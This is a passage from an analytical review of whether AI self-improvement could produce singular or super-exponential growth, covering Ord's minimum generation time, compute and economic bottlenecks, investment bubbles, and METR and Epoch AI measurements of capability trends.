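Whether growth reaches a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it is in practice, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first loop, each trip multiplies A by 2 to the power A, and the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 months and so on. This loop never reaches a singularity, but if A starts at 1, A has more than 600 digits after four trips, which take just over two months. In the second loop, the trips shorten very slightly faster, but they add only 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on to A. This produces a singularity after more than eight years, but A rises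 by only about 2 in the first two months. For anyone concerned about sudden change, the loop without a singularity is therefore far more worrying.

### Ord's phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum, and if each generation still improves AI by a fixed proportion, growth goes through four phases. At first, growth is exponential, at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. As generations approach their minimum length, growth settles into a faster exponential set by machine speed. Finally, AI runs out of room for improvement and growth levels off.

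Suppose each trip doubles A, the first trip takes a year, and each later trip takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Without a minimum trip time, A reaches infinity after ten years. With a minimum of one month, the trips stop getting shorter after about nine years and two months, when A has doubled 24 times. From then on, A doubles every month. By the ten-year mark it has doubled nine more times, to about 500 times its level when the acceleration ended.

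On this account, growth is super-exponential during the transition and then settles at a faster exponential, so both models could be correct about the same technology at different times.

In the example, the versions with and without a minimum are identical for more than nine years, so data from those years couldn't show whether a minimum existed. In reality, the trips would probably approach their minimum gradually, which would give some warning. Studying the loop directly would still help, and Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

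The assumption of proportional gains matters as much as the minimum trip length. If each trip added a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth at machine speed would be linear. If r stayed above 1, each trip would add a larger proportion than the last, and growth would stay super-exponential even with trips at their minimum length, though it could never reach infinity in a finite time. If r were below 1, the proportional gains would shrink and growth would slow.

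A minimum generation time is a strong argument against singular growth but a much weaker argument for a faster exponential. Exponential growth still requires either that r be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence, or that the supply of computers grow steadily. Ord finds proportional gains plausible but says little about why they should stay proportional.

Others doubt that the gains would be large enough. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

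Ord also thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion, though he finds the possibility credible, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of a July 2026 interview. Progress might flatten as research becomes more complex, and AI might not supply the rare new ideas the field has depended on. Ord was impressed that AI had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, connecting two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related. But he said AI systems had not yet shown the creativity to invent new concepts.

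### How long real loops take

AI research contains many feedback loops, and some take far longer than others. The slowest loops run through chip factories. AI could help develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, but Ord thinks such a loop takes decades.

Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and other data, takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading system took about three months and that major new models came one to two years apart. Post-training, which adjusts a model after that stage, can improve it without repeating pretraining. The fastest loops involve agent software, the program that gives a model tools and instructions. An AI agent can rewrite that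 software in seconds.

The minimum generation time for AI progress as a whole is the length of the shortest loop that can keep producing substantial gains, not the seconds that the quickest loops take. Ord expects those quick loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. For example, an agent that kept redesigning its own software while the underlying model didn't change might get somewhat better, but it probably wouldn't improve without limit.

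A slow loop need not hold up a faster one. AI software could improve many times over on existing chips while engineers were still building the next factory. But once the software had little room left to improve, the pace of progress would depend on the slower loop.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Ord's paper, which is only three months old. The closest thing to a counterargument is the note on retraining that Forethought published a year and a half earlier. Forethought points out there that a company can use better training methods to save time as well as to build better models. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided it can still spread the work across all its chips.

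In the note's central estimate, software must double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software research doubles. With retraining, one more doubling is needed to halve the training time, so the pace of the whole loop doubles after about six, and acceleration takes only about 20 percent longer. The delay is proportionally much larger if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of research, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

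The delay also grows if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought simulated this case with software that has to double three times before the pace of research doubles:

| Assumption about training | Time until the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|
| No retraining needed | 5 months |
| First training run takes 30 days | 10 months |
| First training run takes 100 days | 16 months |

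The simulations reach infinity because they put no limit on how fast training can get, so they can't refute Ord's argument that there is one. They do show that the need to retrain is not enough by itself to stop acceleration, and that today's three-month runs are a poor guide to how short a run could get. Cutting a run from three months to one day would take a 90-fold gain in training efficiency, or about six and a half doublings, which is a lot but doesn't look impossible.

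If a delay lengthens every step by the same proportion, each step could still be faster than the last, which a fixed minimum time per step would eventually prevent. AI systems have learned today's research methods from a vast amount of human writing and code, and no such material would exist for methods that AI invented itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this shortage of training data would make each new step harder by roughly the same proportion.

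If every step in Solomonoff's series takes 50 percent longer, the steps last 3, 1.5 and 0.75 years and so on, and the singularity comes after six years instead of four. If every step instead takes one extra month, the steps last 25, 13, 7, 4 and 2.5 months and so on, approaching one month. Growth then settles into an exponential with a doubling time of one month, and there is no singularity.

### Can small, continuous updates avoid the minimum?

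Perhaps an AI company wouldn't need distinct generations. It could update its systems every hour, and under Ord's theorem the gains can be tiny as long as they add up without bound.

The generation time is different from the time between updates. Suppose that an idea takes a month to get from the AI system that proposes it to an improved system that is doing research. If the company installs an update every hour, progress looks smooth, but the generation time is still a month because each update depends on research that AI did a month earlier.

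Ord covers this case with a delay equation, in which the speed of progress today depends on the level of A one generation time ago. If the delay is always a month, the speed throughout each month depends only on levels from the month before. Those levels are finite, so A is still finite at the end of the month, and likewise at the end of every later month. Continuous updates therefore can't produce singular growth if the delay has a minimum.

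Breaking a step into smaller pieces doesn't raise the growth rate either. An improvement of 30 percent a month is the same as an improvement of about 0.9 percent a day. Small updates help only if they get better AI into use sooner.

Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run a model, can take effect without a new training run. Forethought thinks these could allow very fast acceleration, while Ord thinks they would soon run out. Neither estimates how far such improvements could go before a new model became necessary, and their practical disagreement depends largely on this.

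### How fast could machine-speed growth be?

The growth rate at machine speed depends on the minimum generation time and on how much A grows with each trip around the loop. The table shows how much A would grow in a year under various assumptions.

| Generation time | 10 percent gain per trip | Doubling on each trip |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.5-fold | 16-fold |
| One month | 3.1-fold | 4,100-fold |
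| One week | 140-fold | 4.5 quadrillion-fold |
| One day | 1.3 quadrillion-fold | a number with 110 digits |

The range is so wide that we can infer almost nothing about safety from growth "settling at a faster exponential." A monthly loop that raised A by 10 percent each time would roughly triple A every year, which is about the rate assumed for AI software today in some recent models. A weekly loop with the same gain would produce more than four years of that progress in one year. Shorter loops would probably achieve less each time, so the most extreme combinations of speed and gain are unlikely.

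Physics does little to narrow the range. Sandberg (2018) found that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed, although communication and sensing have reached theirs. A signal can cross a data center in about a microsecond, so the speed of light won't force a software loop to take weeks or even days. Training runs and physical experiments are more likely to set the minimum time per loop.

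### Ceilings on capability

Even a very fast exponential matters only while AI still has room to improve. Ord lists several limits on that improvement, some much lower than others. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn about the world, lose some unfairly balanced games and be unable to reliably predict chaotic systems. Resources are another limit, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expansion beyond it would be slow.

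Growth could also stop far below these limits. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be much worse than some other design. Training data may be missing for skills that people can't put into words. An intelligence explosion might stall early because of some weakness in the AI that began it. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels of capability, and some may fall well short of omniscience.

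Forethought is more optimistic about data. It agrees that training data becomes harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts, because AI then has no one to copy. But setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so AI could create better training material than people can. Forethought expects progress to slow once, when AI passes the human level, and then to accelerate again.

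The order of Ord's phases depends on which limit comes first. In the earlier example, A had to grow about 17-million-fold before the trips reached their one-month minimum. If the ceiling were only 4,000 times the starting level, A would reach it after about 12 doublings, when each trip still took more than three months. Growth would go straight from acceleration to a plateau, with no machine-speed exponential. If the minimum were one day, a loop that gained 10 percent per trip could grow 4,000-fold in less than three months.

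## Could compute and hard-to-automate work limit the speed-up?

An intelligence explosion could also slow down because of a bottleneck, a part of the work that never speeds up. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can't help with 10 of them, perhaps because someone has to wait for cells to grow. If AI did the other 90 days' work instantly, the project would still take 10 days. Research would go ten times as fast, and no further improvement in AI would make it any faster.

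If s is the share of the work that stays at human speed and AI does the rest k times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share at human speed | AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

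A technology that would grow exponentially at human speed therefore moves to a faster exponential. If a fixed 10 percent of the work stays at human speed, the growth rate levels off near ten times the old one, even if the AI doing the research keeps getting better.

But the human share of the work may not be fixed. If AI halved it every year, the cap on the speed-up would go from 10 to 20 to 40, and the growth rate could keep rising without limit. If the share fell to zero, there would be no cap. The argument for a faster exponential therefore holds only if the human share stops shrinking, and the existence of some task that AI can't do today isn't enough to show that it will.

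*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the rate of shrinkage as a number to estimate. It is the percentage by which the human-only share of research tasks falls when AI technology improves by 1 percent. If it were 1, a tenfold improvement would cut a 10 percent share to 1 percent and raise the cap on the speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. However, the model includes only the limit from human work and leaves out any shortage of computing power for training or experiments.

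Amdahl's law also assumes that nothing can stand in for the slow step, but often something can, at least partly. Careful planning, for example, can make an experiment unnecessary. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, and then even an infinite amount of one leaves output finite.

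### Computing power for experiments

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and it needs computers to test them. Automation could multiply the thinking very quickly, but new chips take much longer to arrive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for each value of σ when computing power is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, acceleration requires only that the returns to research exceed 1, as in the equations for automated research.
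- If σ is exactly 1, the returns have to exceed 1 divided by labor's share of research costs. With a share of one third, the threshold would be 3.
- If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to researchers and the companies bought far more computing power per employee. The baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that when the relative price of computing power halves, companies use about six times as much of it per employee. Their spending therefore shifts toward computing power, as we'd expect if it and researchers are substitutes.

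Because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one, the alternative estimate counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. Those models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to the cost of a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still shifted their spending toward computing. If researchers could have replaced experiments, companies should have cut back on experiments, so this pattern suggests that the two are complements. The estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

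The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research needs calculations or experiments at full scale. The data aren't good enough to show which is right, because there are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That report implies that experiments took about 25 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate of 90 percent. A constant error in this ratio wouldn't bias the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the estimate based on experiments. The baseline estimate is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just below the threshold,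 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently.

The limit from computing power therefore depends heavily on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, a company could run a thousand times as many. But this would be a one-time gain, and computing power would limit progress again unless AI kept getting better at learning from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales and might find better ways to do so. They call the evidence on computing power mixed, which seems right.

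AI companies could produce better evidence themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Bottlenecks can also arise within the software. If an AI system depends on two processes that cost the same to run, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the part that AI hasn't improved. They expect the largest gains where checking an idea takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model. Some of the easier gains are also limited. If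 a program already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

### Weak links in the economy

Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two hundred years ago, but musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. When an industry improves quickly, its products become cheaper and can shrink as a share of spending, while the products of slow-improving industries take up a larger share. The growth of the whole economy then depends increasingly on the industries that improve least.

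Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017, treating AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, growth can explode if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. But growth can stay modest even when automation is nearly complete, because the remaining tasks are essential. Erdil and Besiroglu explain that this helps reconcile centuries of automation with steady growth.

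Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, since a chain is no stronger than its weakest one. They calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy's costs and nothing else changed:

output rises by a factor of (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. Cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, accounts for perhaps a third. The table applies the formula to both, and to a hypothetical case in which 90 percent of the economy is automated.

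| Infinitely productive machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.01-fold | 1.02-fold | 1.06-fold |
| All cognitive work (one third) | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 90% of the economy | 2.7-fold | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, so infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. At 0.5, the formula gives the same tenfold cap as Amdahl's law for a 10 percent share. In the last row, the cap ranges from about threefold to 1,000-fold for the same remaining tasks, so the argument depends heavily on σ. The formula also doesn't account for people changing jobs. If people whose work was automated moved to the tasks that machines couldn't do, output would rise further.

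Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation leads to more ideas and more ideas lead to more automation. In the slower of their two scenarios, machines keep improving relative to people at the average rate for US business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year. Economic growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. After that, it depends on the last few tasks:

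- If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes.
- If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about half a percent a year, the rate at which people themselves get more productive.
- If the human share shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, growth climbs very slowly to about 19 percent a year and stays there.

The same model can therefore produce super-exponential growth, a faster exponential or a slowdown, and the three paths look the same for the first 75 years. In the faster scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

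Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis supports the idea of weak links. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, the US private sector would have lost 87 percent of its later productivity growth. Better machines helped mainly because they spread to more tasks. But Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to estimate when machines took over each task. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They call the numbers preliminary.

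In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. They disagree more about timing than about how the economy works. Historical data on how quickly machines took over past tasks can't show how quickly AI will take over the rest.

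In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015, revised 2021), William Nordhaus tested for an approaching explosion in economic growth. For him, the key issue was whether information technology could substitute for ordinary inputs. If it could, its share of the economy should grow as it got cheaper. The tests suggested that a singularity wasn't near, but they used data from before today's AI systems, so they can't rule out a change in direction since then.

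More recent evidence also shows little effect on the economy so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Daron Acemoglu predicted in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and calculated 0.7 points a year. Jones expects AI to keep improving very rapidly but add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

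Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might accelerate in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check, while work in messier fields improves slowly. Weak links in the rest of the economy would not stop this acceleration, because AI can speed up AI research without hospitals or building sites becoming more productive.

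Weak links also give little protection against harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that they may delay the benefits of AI but bring some of its dangers sooner, because disrupting one essential part of a system can be enough to make the whole system fail. For example, someone could use an AI system that was superhuman only at software to hack the financial system, long before the economy had grown much richer.

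### Can the wider economy restart the loop?

The US economy's low returns to research, about 0.3, don't count the machines and AI workers that extra output can buy. Let b be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines and AI workers grows by 1 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic when

r + b > 1

If r is 0.32, b only has to be slightly above 0.68. If doubling the number of factories, computers and AI workers could double output, b would be 1.

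They also calculate how fast the economy could grow without any technological progress. They assume that an AI worker needs about 10^15 operations per second, which matches some estimates for the human brain. At the hardware prices they used, that costs roughly $15,000 per worker. If the economy invested a fifth of its output in more AI workers and other capital, it could grow by more than 30 percent a year. This would be a faster exponential, since technology would not be improving.

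These results assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks, which proponents of the weak-links argument doubt. Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including shortages of land and energy and a preference for human-made goods. They complain that many critics name a limit without calculating how much growth it would allow. A land shortage, for example, might hardly matter at twice today's output but matter a great deal at a thousand times that level. Still, they regard regulation and some physical shortages as credible reasons why growth might not explode.

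*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that feedback could overcome bottlenecks. It models research as a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For instance, better software can help design chips, and better chips let researchers run more software. Higher output also pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes super-exponential when these technological and economic loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

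A network of technologies can speed up even when each one would slow down on its own. Suppose that when software gets 1 percent better, the yearly gain in software rises by 0.7 percent and the yearly gain in hardware by 0.4 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in hardware raises hardware's yearly gain by 0.7 percent and software's by 0.4 percent. A technology that is 1 percent more advanced needs a 1 percent larger yearly gain just to keep its growth rate constant. If only one of the two improves, its yearly gain rises by just 0.7 percent, so its growth rate falls. But when both get 1 percent better, each one's yearly gain rises by 1.1 percent, and their growth rates go up.

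For a larger network, researchers arrange these effects in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of feedback across the whole network. Growth accelerates when this eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1. A field with returns to research well below the threshold can therefore still contribute to an explosion.

Davidson and colleagues fitted a simple simulation to recent trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, the simulation reached a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation spreads quickly enough to keep shrinking the share of work left to humans.

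The simulation assumes that AI does all software research from the start, which is a much more demanding assumption than 5 percent automation elsewhere. Whether and when AI could do all of that work is one of the main disputes, and the six years begin only once it does. Because the model reaches infinity, it also can't include a minimum time for each trip around the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest. The simulation shows that modest automation elsewhere could be enough for an explosion if software research were fully automated, but it is much weaker evidence that one will happen within six years.

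Money links these loops, and it can run short. If spending on AI were 1 percent of world output and tripled every year, it would exceed all of today's output in a little over four years. Cunningham and colleagues mention that AI companies could "run out of GDP", meaning that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for more research. They also report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of new computers would threaten a faster exponential too, if returns to research were below 1 and growth therefore depended on a steadily growing supply of computers.

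### Outside money and bubbles

Investors can keep spending more than AI earns, at least for a while. This can make a growth curve bend upward even if better AI doesn't speed up further AI progress. In the following example, a company's research spending from its own revenue doubles every year. Investors add an amount that starts much smaller but grows fivefold every year, until they stop increasing it after year 4.

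| Year | From revenue | From investors | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 2.3-fold |
| 2 | 400 | 250 | 650 | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 800 | 1,250 | 2,050 | 3.2-fold |
| 4 | 1,600 | 6,250 | 7,850 | 3.8-fold |
| 5 | 3,200 | 6,250 | 9,450 | 1.2-fold |

For four years the budget looks super-exponential, although both parts of it are growing exponentially. Then the growth rate collapses.

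In the 2009 post *Singularity or Bust* for the Foresight Institute, Hall warned that super-exponential curves are common in markets and usually mark a bubble rather than a move to a faster growth mode. Hall compared a bubble to a Ponzi scheme that nobody has to organize. Bubbles can last for years, and according to research Hall cited, the one that ended in October 1987 had begun at least four years earlier. Hall therefore asked whether super-exponential growth in AI, when it appeared, would be a bubble or a move to a faster growth mode.

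Cunningham and colleagues report that investors, not customers, pay for most of AI companies' spending. According to Chan and colleagues, leading AI companies are investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Relying on investors doesn't by itself make this spending a bubble, since they may be paying early for a loop that will later support itself.

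Revenue is the better test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it grows around threefold a year, though some companies, such as Anthropic, are well off that trend. The world's supply of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Revenue is growing almost as fast as computing power, which is hard to explain by investors' enthusiasm alone. But a steady tripling is exponential growth, and these average rates, from data up to mid-2026, can't show whether growth is speeding up.

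If investors did pull back, the chips and software would still work, so AI capability wouldn't fall the way share prices do, but the supply of new computers would grow more slowly. If the returns to research were above 1 and computing power wasn't a bottleneck, software progress could keep accelerating on the existing machines. Otherwise, progress would slow along with the spending.

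## Do measures of AI capability show steady acceleration or one change of pace?

Researchers have to test AI systems to find out how capable they have become, because chips, spending and revenue measure only what goes into AI and what customers pay for it. On most tests that go back far enough, progress sped up around 2024. A single shift to a faster trend fits the results slightly better than continuous acceleration, and there are signs of a second speed-up since late 2025.

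### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) presents the original version of METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a short time and fail at long ones. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in the time people take, at which it succeeds half the time.

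METR finds this length by fitting an S-shaped curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a is 1 and h is two hours, the model succeeds at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent time horizon, which METR also reports, is therefore half an hour. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

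*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 about 40 minutes in December 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours that spring.

### The falling doubling time

In March 2025, METR published its first estimate, that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend.

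| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth among recent models, but some of the latest speed-up comes from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which steepened the line between them. The long-run figure for the new tasks also relies on old results for models before 2023.

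The faster growth could be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written soon after the January update, attributes it to reinforcement learning. Companies had been spending little on this kind of training, so they could expand it much faster than their total computing power, but only until it took up a large share of that total. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doublings every three and a half months would still leave models with horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend. The growth rate would have risen and then fallen back, which fits neither the super-exponential model nor a lasting faster exponential.

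A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the 80 percent horizons already looked like this. They had stagnated after GPT-4, grown quickly until OpenAI's o3, and then returned to their earlier slope from a higher level.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot. So the predicted slowdown hasn't clearly arrived.

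### What the tasks can and can't measure

To measure a horizon accurately, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. The January suite had few tasks hard enough for the newest models, so the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

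Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalyzes the data in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. The reanalysis couldn't check whether METR had assigned its more skilled testers to the harder tasks. If it did, its times for hard tasks would be too short, and the horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates.

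The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, but beyond that range longer tasks get steadily harder. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

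The acceleration looks more impressive because the horizon grew faster over the harder part of its range. Going by Lee's figures, it doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, when it was mostly in the easier part, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or competing against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Witkin thinks the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects to the 50 percent standard because an assistant that fails half the time isn't reliable. The graph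 for 80 percent success has the same general shape but much shorter horizons.

These are good reasons not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do two days of someone's job, but they are weaker reasons to doubt that progress sped up, unless the tests have become less representative as the models improved.

### Eight curves and four measures

A shorter doubling time could come from one change of pace or from continuing acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared the two on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning problems on which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

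Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. For METR's data, it fitted them to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth. The table shows what each curve implies for the horizon itself.

| Curve fitted to the logarithm of the horizon | Growth of the horizon |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Exponential |
| One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Faster exponential, possibly with a jump |
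| A line with at most one bend | Exponential or faster exponential |
| A line that steepens with the logarithm of time | Super-exponential but finite |
| Quadratic | Super-exponential but finite |
| Power of time above 1 | Super-exponential but finite |
| Exponential | Double exponential, finite |
| Hyperbola | Singular |

A flexible curve can match past data well just by fitting the noise, so Epoch AI judged each curve by its predictions. It fitted each curve to the early results only, measured how well the curve predicted later ones, then added one more result and repeated the process. The main comparison used prediction errors over the following six months. Epoch AI also left out parts of the data to see whether a different curve then predicted best.

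For the three measures that had accelerated since 2023, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant growth rate, so the steeper line for reasoning models shows a faster exponential.

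The win was narrow, and six months is too short to distinguish two straight lines from a steadily accelerating curve. Suppose one horizon doubles every four months, while another first doubles in four months and then takes 10 percent less time for each doubling than for the one before. After six months, the first horizon has grown 2.8-fold and the second 2.9-fold. That three percent difference is too small to detect when the uncertainty about a single model can cover more than a tenfold range.

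It is also uncertain whether reasoning caused the change. Over the same few months, companies began using more computing power to run their models and more reinforcement learning to train them. Epoch AI therefore calls the split between reasoning and other models imperfect.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted its results best. This may be because companies haven't focused their training on the restricted conditions WeirdML uses. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

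The measures that did accelerate mostly test programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in both fields, and reinforcement learning works best when it can reward correct answers automatically. Progress may not have sped up on tasks where success is harder to check. Models did poorly on two such tasks in METR's November tests. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This shows that AI is weaker at judgment, though a single round of tests can't show how fast its judgment is improving.

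The agreement between measures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that METR's task suite could by itself produce a bend in the trend. The suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and a long task is roughly a series of short steps that must all go right. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes a 20-step task 36 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it completes the task 67 percent of the time. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

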